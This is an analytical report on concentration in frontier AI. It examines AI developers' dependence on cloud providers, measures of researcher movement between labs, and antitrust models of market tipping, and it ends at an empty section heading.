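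Cloud companies often invest in and compete with the developers they supply. Google rents compute to Anthropic, holds shares in it and sells a rival model, Gemini, so it profits from Anthropic's growth but also loses customers to it. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) quotes Gail Slater, a former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, who worries that a dominant cloud provider could favour its own AI products through pricing, bundling or preferential access to compute.

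Fast growth increases this dependence. Anthropic's spending on compute grows about fourfold a year. If prices stay the same, three quarters of the compute it uses a year from now will be compute it doesn't have today. A cloud company could slow Anthropic down without breaking any contract by declining to sell it more compute.

### What to record

An analyst can describe a developer's dependence with six measures.

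| Measure | What to record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Largest supplier's share | Its part of all the compute the developer uses | Whether anyone else has spare capacity |
| Contract length and minimum spending | Years remaining, and the minimum as a share of the expected bill | Compute the developer needs beyond the contract |
| Exclusivity and first refusal | Who may supply the developer, and who may sell its models | Technical ties with the same effect |
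| Equity and revenue sharing | Stakes, voting rights, percentages, caps and end dates | Influence through regular meetings and shared data |
| Changing to another type of chip | Months of engineering and money spent | Time spent waiting for the new chips |
| Power to cut off supply | Who could do it, and how much notice they must give | Chip makers and governments further up the chain |

An exclusive contract may require a developer to rent compute from only one cloud company, or it may give that company the sole right to resell the developer's models. A right of first refusal is weaker because it only lets the cloud company take a new contract before the developer offers it to anyone else.

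The largest supplier's share indicates how hard that supplier would be to replace. If a supplier with share *s* withdraws, the others have to increase their supply by a fraction *s*/(1 − *s*) to replace it. This is an increase of one third if the supplier provided a quarter of the total, and a doubling if it provided half.

### What was in the early contracts

The best evidence on these contracts comes from *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency. The FTC used its legal powers to obtain internal documents from five companies. The table gives the publicly reported sums.

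| Partnership | Cloud company's investment | Developer's commitment to spend on its cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, excluding any commitment tied to the last $4 billion invested |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

FTC staff call this arrangement circular spending, because much of the investment returns to the investor as payment for cloud services. The arrangement also reduces the investor's risk. One cloud company noted internally that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner failed.

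The contracts also gave cloud companies influence and information. At least one developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as those it sold directly, so it could not release a new model first through its own service. At least one cloud company received weekly data on its partner's revenue. One cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive, and one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. The FTC redacted the names, so outsiders cannot tell whether these examples involve one company or several.

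FTC staff did not conclude that any of this was illegal or harmed competition. They had documents only from the partners, up to September 2024, and they said a full analysis would need evidence from other companies.

### OpenAI: from one supplier to several

Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, when it invested its first $1 billion, and the two companies reaffirmed the arrangement in January 2023. Microsoft also built a supercomputer for OpenAI's sole use. OpenAI had no comparable alternative to Microsoft, whose chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, his company had the rights, staff and computing power to continue the work alone.

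By 2026, OpenAI was renting computing capacity mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI. In February it also signed a much larger agreement with Amazon. Index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity* reports that Amazon would invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and that OpenAI would add $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS). The addition averages $12.5 billion a year, about three quarters of what OpenAI spent on cloud computing in 2025. If that spending tripled in 2026, $12.5 billion would cover only about a quarter of it.

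OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their agreement in April 2026. The table combines the terms Microsoft (2026) announced with the 20% rates reported by Epoch AI and by Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026).

| Term | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of OpenAI's models by cloud companies | Exclusive to Microsoft | Open to any cloud company |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive | Non-exclusive, until 2032 |
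| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | 20% of revenue from OpenAI models it hosted | None |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% revenue share | Same rate until 2030, with a cap on the total |

The new agreement mainly changed who could sell OpenAI's models. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained in an April memo that the Microsoft partnership limited the company's reach among business customers. The agreement did less to change who could supply OpenAI's compute, because the company already had contracts with AWS and Google Cloud, as Foley (2026) notes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*.

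Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models in exchange for no longer sharing revenue from those it resells, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). Microsoft remains a major shareholder and OpenAI's primary cloud partner. OpenAI's products still launch first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. OpenAI also has a narrower exclusive deal with AWS, the only outside cloud distributor of OpenAI's business platform, Frontier.

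OpenAI is clearly less dependent on Microsoft than it was in 2023, but it is hard to say how much less because neither company publishes Microsoft's share of OpenAI's compute.

### Anthropic: two investors and three kinds of chip

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic never relied on a single cloud provider. In 2023 it took investments from both Amazon and Google and rented compute from both. Both hold non-voting shares, according to the FTC. In 2026 Anthropic added CoreWeave as a supplier and also began renting the Colossus 1 data centre from SpaceX.

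Amazon's data centres for Anthropic are so large that outsiders can roughly estimate Amazon's share of Anthropic's compute. Epoch AI estimates that two sites, in Indiana and Mississippi, gave Anthropic the equivalent of 500,000 to 700,000 H100s at the end of 2025. That is 42% to 59% of Epoch AI's median estimate of Anthropic's total compute. Amazon also rents Nvidia chips to Anthropic, so its full share was probably higher. If Amazon had withdrawn, the other suppliers would have had to roughly double what they provided to make up for the loss.

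Anthropic's minimum spending commitment would have been a misleading measure of its dependence on Amazon. Its 2023 contract with Amazon reportedly required it to spend $4 billion over five years, or $0.8 billion a year. That was about a third of Anthropic's total cloud bill of $2.5 billion in 2024, and only 12% of its $6.8 billion bill in 2025. Anthropic was evidently buying far more than the contract required, so the minimum did little to keep it with Amazon.

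Anthropic's need for outside money tied it more strongly to its cloud providers. Its cloud bill in 2025 was about one and a half times its revenue of $4.5 billion, so investors had to cover the difference. The $10.55 billion that Amazon and Google had agreed to invest was slightly more than Anthropic's reported cloud spending for 2024 and 2025 combined. This dependence has since weakened, because by the end of March 2026 Anthropic was earning revenue faster than it was spending on compute.

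Anthropic also shares revenue with the cloud companies that sell its models. It reportedly gives them about half of its gross margin on those sales, which came to $360 million in 2025, or 8% of its revenue.

Amazon depends on Anthropic too. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic may have used about 58% of the Trainium2 chips Amazon had deployed. Amazon would struggle to find another customer for so many chips at short notice, so it is less likely to cut Anthropic off suddenly. For each contract, an analyst should therefore record both the supplier's share of the developer's compute and the developer's share of the supplier's sales.

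### The cost of changing chips

Amazon's Trainium2 chips probably provided about half of Anthropic's computing power, measured by electricity. Software written for one type of chip doesn't run directly on another, because Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, and Amazon's, Neuron, each support only their own company's chips. As of late 2024, Amazon supplied Trainium only in its own data centres, so a developer using Trainium would have had to rewrite its chip software to leave Amazon's cloud.

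There is little public evidence on how long it takes an AI developer to move to another cloud provider. OpenAI agreed to move its services to Azure in July 2019. FTC staff infer that it was still doing so 17 months later, because a December 2020 change to OpenAI's public code carried the note "move to azure". That code was for GPT-2, by then an old model, so OpenAI may have moved its important systems much earlier. Coding agents have also improved greatly since 2020 and could make a move faster today.

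A fast-growing developer may be able to reduce its dependence on a supplier without moving its existing work. If its compute quadruples each year, it has about seven times as much after 17 months. A supplier that started with half of the developer's compute and received no new orders would then provide about 7%. The developer would still need other companies with chips to rent, and its software would have to run on those chips. Anthropic is well placed because it already uses Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips. OpenAI relies mostly on Nvidia, so it can move between clouds more easily than between chip designers.

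### When the same few companies supply everyone

When developers spread their rentals across more clouds, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of each developer's suppliers can fall while the HHI of the whole market stays the same. Suppose developers A and B rent the same amount of compute, A only from cloud 1 and B only from cloud 2. If each then splits its rentals equally between the two clouds, each developer's supplier HHI falls from 10,000 to 5,000, a large drop in dependence by this measure. The market HHI stays at 5,000 because each cloud still provides half of the developers' combined compute. If cloud 1 withdraws after the change, both developers lose half their compute, whereas before it A would have lost everything and B nothing.

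OpenAI and Anthropic have both added cloud providers since 2023, when OpenAI relied on Microsoft, and Anthropic on Amazon and Google. By 2026 Amazon, Google and CoreWeave all had contracts with both developers, and Microsoft was selling both developers' models. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and agreed to invest in OpenAI. Each developer now has more bargaining power with any one supplier, but some suppliers may learn about both developers' plans.

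Shared suppliers can also fail. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes a Microsoft outage from 12 to 14 November 2026 that disrupted government services, healthcare, schools and policing. Using several suppliers protects a developer against an outage at one of them, but it gives less protection against a shortage of Nvidia chips, which could affect all of OpenAI's main suppliers at once.

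An extra supplier also helps only if it has capacity to spare. In late 2023, some developers waited months to rent AI chips from the major clouds. In a 2023 internal document obtained by the FTC, one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed chips in short bursts. Large developers can reserve capacity on several clouds, which leaves less for everyone else during a shortage. Large developers could therefore become less dependent on cloud providers while smaller ones become more dependent.

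Adding suppliers reduces a developer's dependence on each one. For the industry as a whole, the benefit depends on whether the new suppliers bring new capacity and different chips. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX helped more than another contract with an existing hyperscaler would have, because it gave Anthropic a new supplier that owns large data centres.

### What the UK and EU found

The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) found that fewer than 1% of cloud customers in general switch provider each year. Even at 1% a year, about 90% would still be with their original provider after ten years. Some large customers use several clouds, but they usually spend most of their money with one.

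AWS and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024, and Google had 5% to 10%. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that AWS and Microsoft had significant market power and had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. It estimated that if prices were 5% too high, UK customers would overpay by about £500 million a year.

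Egress fees, which cloud companies charge for moving data out, were one of the barriers to switching. The CMA's *Appendix M Egress fees analysis of customers cost scenarios* warns that comparing these fees with a customer's whole cloud bill can make them look too small. Suppose a customer spends £1 million a year on cloud services, including £100,000 on a data-heavy application, and pays £20,000 to move that application's data. The fee is 2% of the whole bill but 20% of the application's annual cost.

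Egress fees probably matter much less to a frontier developer. At an illustrative price of 5 cents per gigabyte, moving 100 petabytes would cost $5 million, less than 0.1% of Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025. The developer would have more trouble finding enough chips and adapting its software to them.

The CMA did not find that minimum-spend agreements harmed competition, because rival cloud providers could profitably compete against them. FTC staff were more worried that such commitments could lock in AI developers. The CMA studied the whole cloud market, while the FTC studied developers that received investment from the cloud providers they paid. Anthropic's modest minimum commitment is one case that supports the CMA's view, but the CMA did not assess the effect of combining investment with a spending commitment.

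The CMA also found that AI had not yet materially changed competition between cloud companies. A small number of customers, mainly AI developers, bought most of the specialized AI computing, and ordinary cloud services were no substitute for it. The figure of less than 1% is therefore weak evidence of how easily OpenAI or Anthropic can change suppliers. Both were adding suppliers while most other customers kept the ones they had.

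In March 2026, AWS and Microsoft agreed to drop egress fees for UK customers who switch providers, for at least 180 days. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software through the UK digital markets competition* (2026) says the CMA's board would review progress after six months. The CMA decided to investigate Microsoft's business software rather than open the formal investigations into the two clouds that its 2025 inquiry had recommended. One reason was that Microsoft had made no material progress on licensing terms that make its software more expensive to use on rival clouds.

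In November 2025 the European Commission opened three investigations under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes special duties on large digital platforms known as gatekeepers. Two concerned AWS and Azure. Neither service met the numerical thresholds for automatic designation as a gatekeeper, which include 45 million monthly users in the EU. Cloud companies sell mostly through contracts with businesses, so their individual users are hard to count. In June 2026 the Commission still took the preliminary position that both should be gatekeepers.

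On 8 December 2026 the Commission designated both companies. Kirkwood reports that the Commission found that proprietary technical features made it difficult for customers to switch, and that large investments in AI were reinforcing the two companies' position. The companies must let customers move data continuously and switch between software services on their clouds. They have six months to comply and face fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover if they don't.

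These duties may help a bank or a hospital more than a frontier developer. They make it easier to move data and software, but they do not create spare AI chips or end a cloud company's stake in a developer. The Commission's third investigation, into whether the DMA can deal effectively with the cloud market, was still open in December.

### Contracts as a warning

Contracts can show a change in dependence long before it appears in compute data. OpenAI's February agreement with Amazon covers spending into the next decade, but the public figures on chip ownership available in November 2026 ended with 2025. A new exclusive contract, a larger equity stake or a very large order for one supplier's chips could therefore serve as a leading indicator of a change in dependence.

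The announced sums are less reliable. Amazon's promise of "up to" $50 billion is a ceiling, and companies can renegotiate. In 2023, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft seemed to promise long exclusivity, but three years later OpenAI had several suppliers. Contract length shows what the parties intended when they signed, but a fast-growing developer can gain the bargaining power to change the terms.

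Most of the terms of developers' cloud contracts are also secret. The FTC sent its orders for information in January 2024 and published its staff's findings a year later, with many of the most useful details redacted. Outsiders don't know how much notice a major supplier would have to give before cutting off OpenAI or Anthropic, so they can't calculate how long a cloud company could wait before it lost the power to restrain a developer. A competition authority could ask for the notice periods, expiry dates and largest suppliers' shares every year, which would be much more useful than another list of announced deals.

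Even with complete data, a fall in dependence could reduce one risk while increasing another. A developer with several suppliers is harder for any one cloud company to exploit, which is reassuring if the concern is the power of cloud companies. But it is also harder for any one of them to stop, so the fall removes a possible check on a developer that is using its lead to extend that lead.

Cloud providers may be a weak check on AI developers. A provider that owns shares in a developer loses money by restraining it, and one that sells a rival model may restrain it for its own benefit. If Google cut off Anthropic's compute, for example, Anthropic would fall behind, but Google could take over many of its customers and use the freed chips for Gemini.

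## Measuring the movement of researchers

Records of who works where, unlike counts of chips, can show which companies are gaining unpublished knowledge, such as which experiments failed or which small changes rescued a large training run. A developer cannot take back what a departing researcher knows, whereas a cloud company can stop renting out its chips. Movement also matters more as companies publish less. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by April 2025, Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some papers on generative AI.

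### Three measures of movement

Net flow between two employers is the number of researchers who move from one to the other in a given period, minus the number who move the other way. Retention is the share of an employer's hires from a given period who are still there a fixed time after starting, such as two years. An analyst can also choose a group of senior researchers and calculate what share of them work for the top few employers.

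Retention figures must leave out anyone who has not yet had the full two years in which to leave. Otherwise, a company that hired half its staff last month will appear to have high retention. To measure the share of senior researchers who work at leading companies, the analyst has to fix the list of names before looking up where they work. A list built from those companies' staff will overstate their share.

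When researchers change companies, they take knowledge with them, but unlike with chips, the old employer usually keeps most of it too. If ten researchers move from A to B and ten move from B to A, the net flow is zero, but each company has learned from the other. Net flow is a reasonable measure of research capacity, but to see how far a leader's knowledge is spreading, an analyst should count everyone who leaves the leader for a rival.

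### Who counts as a researcher

Suppose that three companies exchange staff with research job titles over a year as follows. All the numbers are invented.

| | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | – | 10 | 6 |
| From B | 30 | – | 12 |
| From C | 18 | 8 | – |

Company A gains 20 people on net from B and 12 from C, so both rivals seem to be losing researchers to it. Defining more narrowly which researchers to count can reverse that result.

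| Group | B to A | A to B | C to A | A to C | A's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research job titles | 30 | 10 | 18 | 6 | +32 |
| Highly cited authors | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Named authors of a recent model report | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 | −6 |

In this example, A is hiring many junior people while losing those who built its models. Job titles give the largest sample, but some AI companies call most of their technical employees "members of technical staff". Citations favour people who did public work years ago over people who have spent the past three years at a company that publishes little. Authorship of a model report comes closest to identifying who has the relevant knowledge, but it works only if the company names its authors, and it misses anyone hired after the report.

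DeepMind is a real case of such a conflict. It is still hiring more researchers than it is losing, but 13 of the 29 researchers named as authors on its paper about AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures, have left.

Keyword searches also introduce errors. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) traces 109,045 job moves into American listed companies. During data cleaning, it removed 135,550 employee records, about 9.5% of the original sample, partly because "CV" often meant curriculum vitae rather than computer vision.

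### What the company data show

The best recent figures on AI companies come from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. It left out managers and executives. Zeki used public information compiled in August 2026, so it may undercount staff about whom little is public.

The investor SignalFire has older figures, from 2025, which Fortune (2025) reported. Investors often take such figures from professional-network profiles and may own shares in the companies they rank, so it is best to check their figures before relying on them.

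| Company | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research staff since 2022 (Zeki) | Two-year retention (SignalFire) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 67% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | – | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 78% |

DeepMind had nearly the best retention in 2025 but has the lowest ratio of arrivals to departures. Part of the explanation may be that more people have left since, but the ratio also depends heavily on growth. If a company grows by a fraction *g* of its average headcount in a year and loses a fraction *q*, then

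arrivals / departures = 1 + *g*/*q*.

Growth of 152% takes a company from 100 people to 252, a gain equal to 86% of its average headcount. At that growth rate, a ratio of 22 implies that Anthropic loses about 4% of its researchers a year. With the same losses but DeepMind's growth rate, Anthropic's ratio would be about 7. The same method gives a yearly loss of about 14% for OpenAI. SignalFire's retention figures imply yearly losses of about 11% at Anthropic and 18% at OpenAI, so both sources show higher losses at OpenAI but differ on the rates.

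Zeki reports that DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. Slower hiring could explain part of that fall. The starting figure may also be too high, because Google merged its Brain team into DeepMind that April, and Zeki may have counted the transferred staff as arrivals.

Zeki also found that 19.2% of DeepMind's leavers specialized in language models and multimodal systems, compared with 15.6% of its joiners. Nolan calls this a net loss, but with two joiners for every leaver, DeepMind would gain about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost. The number of these specialists may be rising while their share of the staff falls.

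SignalFire's most quoted figure is that DeepMind engineers were almost 11 times as likely to leave for Anthropic as the reverse. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* repeated the ratio without mentioning that it was a year old. If the ratio compares numbers of people, DeepMind's greater size explains part of it. SignalFire's retention figures cover people hired at least two years earlier, according to its wording as reposted in *Anthropic sets the pace in the talent race*, but Fortune described them as covering people hired "over the last two years".

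Tallies of press reports are even less stable. Keenable, a web service, published three counts of moves between AI companies from January 2025 to August 2026. *Meta was the central clearinghouse in the frontier-lab talent market* lists 68 moves, and *Meta pulled 19 of 46 tracked frontier-lab researchers* lists 46. *The talent war runs one way* lists only 14 and concludes that researchers are flowing to OpenAI and Anthropic. A count of moves is of little use unless it comes with the rules for which moves were included.

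### Movement between countries

Stanford HAI uses Zeki's data on people whose papers, datasets or models identify them as AI authors or inventors. The net flow of these people into the United States fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. These figures appear to be monthly averages, which would make the net gain for 2025 about 312 people. The United States has 220,520 AI authors and inventors in total.

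Stanford HAI reports that the number of researchers moving to the United States fell by 80% in one year, but its chart shows net flow, which exaggerates changes in arrivals. If 1,000 people arrive and 700 leave, a 24% drop in arrivals cuts the net gain by 80%. The consultancy BCG (2026) found that international moves by people with PhDs in all fields fell by 19%, which could be consistent with Stanford HAI's figure.

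Zeki's data exclude China, so they cannot show whether the United States is losing researchers to China, its main competitor. A company can also reach the frontier without recruiting from abroad. *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025) describes DeepSeek as staffed entirely by domestic researchers, many of whom had never studied or worked at a university abroad. Tracking only departures from American companies would have given no warning of DeepSeek's rise.

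### Meta's hiring campaign

In 2025 Meta tried to return to the frontier by hiring researchers away from its rivals for Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Alexandr Wang. Keenable's longest list shows 29 people joining Meta from other AI companies and 18 leaving. OpenAI and DeepMind each lost 13 people to Meta, although five went from Meta to OpenAI.

Meta released no new model between Llama 4 in April 2025 and Muse Spark a year later. Muse Spark ranked behind only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models on a general index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said "brings us to the frontier", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Meta says its new AI models on par with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Chen (2026) reports in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* that the larger version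 scored 56 on Artificial Analysis' index, between GPT-6 Astra at 53 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

Meta therefore reached a place near the top about 18 months after releasing Llama 4, although its best model was still about six months behind the leader on Epoch AI's index in September. It is harder to say how much the recruits contributed to Meta's progress, because Epoch AI estimates that Meta's lab also quadrupled its compute during 2025.

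The campaign also made it more expensive for everyone to keep staff. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI sped up the vesting of new employees' stock options and paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million. Large companies can afford this more easily than small followers can, so while the campaign closed the gap between Meta and the leaders, it may have left other companies further behind.

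*AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Tulloch, one of Meta's prominent 2025 hires, delayed his departure until Muse had launched. Meta was still hiring in the summer of 2026. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that Metz, who had left OpenAI for the start-up Thinking Machines and returned to OpenAI early that year, joined Meta in August.

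### Start-ups and purchased teams

Staff who leave leading companies can also create new competitors. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In August 2026, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and three senior colleagues left to found Discovery Loop. David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round.

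Start-ups founded by departing researchers are not always independent of their former employers. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Google will invest in Dean's company, so Google may keep some influence over what its former staff build. Some researchers also return. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Lilian Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year, and that she was reportedly rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement. An analyst who recorded only the founding of Thinking Machines would count it as a loss to OpenAI and miss Weng's reported return.

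Some companies pay to hire a team without buying the company it works for. Google paid more than $2 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, along with part of his team at the chatbot company Character.ai. Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Such a deal can remove a competitor's researchers without changing the number of companies. A flow table should count it as one decision affecting several people, because counting them as separate recruits would exaggerate the buyer's appeal.

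### Resignations over safety

In autumn 2026 some researchers left for reasons unrelated to pay. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers leading a revolt within their own companies. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October.

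A researcher who resigns in protest may not join a rival, in which case the departure lowers retention but doesn't change the net flow between developers. Such departures may still matter for concentration, because the safety argument for having a dominant developer assumes that it would slow down when necessary, and this is less likely if the employees most willing to argue for slowing down have left. Records of movement should therefore include departures to charities, universities and governments, with the person's stated reason, if any.

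### Whether movement extends a lead or closes it

The same data can support two opposite readings. Researchers may join the leader because it has the best models, the most compute and the most valuable shares, and then extend its lead. Researchers who leave the leader spread its knowledge and help others catch up, although they do not take its user data with them.

Anthropic is the best evidence for the first reading. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Few researchers leave Anthropic, so it learns from rivals through hiring while losing little of its own knowledge. But it was growing quickly before it took the lead, and that growth could have attracted both investors and staff.

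*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a database of 535 million employment records to reconstruct moves between listed companies from 2010 to 2022. The top tenth of companies received 56% of AI recruits in 2010 and 73% in 2022. The paper also estimates how past hiring affects new hiring, using a model in which a company that has already made *k* hires attracts new ones in proportion to *k*^α. If α is above 1, an early advantage in hiring grows.

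Li and colleagues found an α of 1.046 for AI staff in the United States, so a company with ten times as many past hires attracts about 11 times as many new ones. For other staff, α was 0.965, so the same company attracts about nine times as many. The difference is small, and they note that the pattern may reflect both past hiring and lasting differences in companies' attractiveness or capacity to hire.

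They also found that in an average year, about 27% of the companies most central to AI hiring in the United States dropped out of that group, compared with under 10% for other jobs. The group is the top tenth of all companies in the network, so much of the turnover may have been among companies far less central than Amazon and Google. The study also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed. It stops in 2022 because later records of job moves were less complete, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use such profiles as an early warning.

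Departures can be misleading, as DeepMind's in the summer of 2026 show. On 7 August, two days after Dean's exit, *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart et al., 2026) called the changes DeepMind's long-term failure. On 28 October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The people who left had probably already done much of their work on that model, so any damage would appear in later ones. Meta's recruits likewise took most of a year to release anything. Movement may predict a change in capability about a year ahead, but these cases are too few to show how reliably.

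One way to test for a feedback loop is to compare when researchers move with when the lead changes. If being ahead attracts researchers, a company's net gain of researchers should rise after it takes the lead and fall after it loses it. If the gain comes first, hiring may be helping to produce the lead. The lead changes often enough to make this comparison possible, but it would require monthly data on when researchers moved.

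### A few dozen people, and automated research

Thirty people are about 0.14% of the researchers Zeki tracks, too few to noticeably change any total, but they could include most of those who know how a particular company trains its best model. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes the network of people at frontier companies as small and dense, and argues that moves by key individuals helped cause some of the industry's major shifts. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, joined Anthropic in June 2026, and two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed. The three know each other's methods, so they may be worth more together than three separate recruits.

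An analyst should keep a fixed list of perhaps a few dozen people for each leading company, drawn from model reports and known technical roles. Fame is a poor way to choose them because prizes and citations reflect old work, and an engineer who keeps a training run from failing may never appear in the news.

AI agents could make total headcount less informative before they affect this short list of researchers, because they already carry out many research tasks but make few of the decisions about which research to pursue. A leading company that replaced junior researchers with agents would hire fewer people, which could look like weakness. If agents later chose the experiments too, more of the company's knowledge would be in its models and code, and departing researchers would take less of it with them. But a small group of departing researchers could also use agents to rebuild what they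 knew much faster, if someone rented them the compute.

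## Antitrust tests for a market that is tipping

Compute, test scores, contracts and hiring records show who is ahead in AI, but they reveal little about whether a lead helps a developer get further ahead. Antitrust economists have studied that question since the 1980s, mostly for products such as game consoles and online marketplaces. Their methods need changes before they fit AI models, because many customers can switch models easily, and because much of a leading developer's advantage comes from its scale and would exist even if its users gained nothing from one another.

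### When a market tips at all

In economics, a market tips when one supplier pulls away from its rivals after gaining an initial advantage, a definition that comes from *Systems Competition and Network Effects* (Katz and Shapiro, 1994). The usual cause is a network effect, in which a product becomes better or more valuable as more people use it. The effect is direct on a telephone network, where each new subscriber is one more person to call. It is indirect for a game console, where more owners attract more games, which attract more owners.

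Network effects don't always make a market tip. *Knife-Edge or Plateau* (Ellison and Fudenberg, 2003) studies buyers and sellers who choose between two marketplaces. Because larger marketplaces usually work better, economists had often treated an even split as a knife edge, where the slightest imbalance would send everyone to the larger side. But a seller who moves there also adds to the competition among sellers. Both effects become tiny as the number of traders grows. Ellison and Fudenberg show that under fairly general conditions the benefit of size shrinks at least as fast as the effect of added competition, so economists can't ignore that competition even in large markets.

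This leaves a wide range of stable splits. Let *R* be the benefit of size divided by the cost of crowding, for whichever group, buyers or sellers, has the higher ratio. In a large market, their theorem implies that the smaller marketplace can survive with any share above

*R*/(1 + 2*R*).

If the two effects are equally strong, *R* is 1 and the smaller marketplace needs at least a third of the traders. If the benefit of size is four times as strong as the other effect, the minimum is about 44%.

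Ellison and Fudenberg give the example of American upholstered furniture factories. Of 219 large plants, 74 were in North Carolina, 52 in Mississippi and 27 in California, while 19 states had none. Several centres coexisted, and places below some critical size had lost the industry or never gained it.

Two or three leading AI developers could likewise share the market for a long time, even with some network effects, while smaller ones fell below the size they needed to survive. AI has no exact counterpart to crowding, because a company that rents a model rarely minds if others rent it too. A chip shortage has a similar effect, since the most popular developer has to slow its service or limit use until it buys enough compute.

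### How much of a leader's share comes from network effects

A company can have a large share simply because its product is better or cheaper. Dubé, Hitsch and Chintagunta (2008), in *Tipping and Concentration in Markets with Indirect Network Effects*, therefore measure tipping as a difference:

tipping = leader's expected share − leader's expected share if network effects were weaker or absent.

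Nobody can observe the second share, so they built a model of the console market to calculate it. Each month, a household without a console buys one of two competing consoles or waits. It values a console at

quality of the console + present value of its games − α × price + chance,

where α measures how much the household cares about money. The supply of games for a console grows with the number of households that own it. The console makers set their prices knowing that a sale today will attract more games and therefore more buyers later, and they also collect a royalty on every game. Households form beliefs about future prices and games, and the model requires those beliefs to match what the companies and other households go on to do. No household buys both consoles.

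Dubé and colleagues fitted the model to American sales of the Sony PlayStation and the Nintendo 64 from 1995 to 2002. The two consoles cost about the same, but Sony sold almost 50% more of them and had more than 3.5 times as many games. Buyers had no statistically significant preference for either console itself, but they clearly valued having more games. The table shows the leader's expected share of all consoles sold after 25 months, averaged over 5,000 simulations.

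| Strength of buyers' taste for games | Two identical consoles | Sony against Nintendo |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the estimate | 50% | 59% |
| The full estimate | 83% | 83% |

Network effects added about 23 percentage points to the leader's share in the realistic case, and up to 26 in other comparisons. They also changed which console usually won. Nintendo's console cost $122 to make, compared with $147 for Sony's, and it won every simulation when network effects were weak. When network effects were at full strength, Sony won 84% of the simulations because it attracted more games for any given number of owners.

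With identical consoles, the market still split about evenly when the taste for games was three quarters as strong as estimated. Someone watching network effects gradually strengthen would have seen almost no change in shares until the market abruptly tipped.

The result also depends on how much buyers value future benefits. Dubé and colleagues assumed that a household values a benefit next month at 0.9 times the same benefit today, which makes a benefit a year away worth 28% as much. At 0.8, that figure falls to 7% and the market does not tip, because buyers who care mainly about the next few months have little reason to guess which console will win. Dubé and colleagues chose 0.9 instead of estimating it, so their finding of strong tipping rests partly on an assumption.

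Lee (2008), in *Discussion*, further objected that complete tipping is less likely because households and game makers can both multi-home, tastes vary, and people choose a console for more than the number of its games. Lee also questioned what it means to "reduce" network effects. For consoles, we can at least imagine buyers who care less about games, but for a chatbot, an analyst would first have to decide whether to remove the benefit of user data, connected apps, or both.

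### The revenue shares of Anthropic and OpenAI

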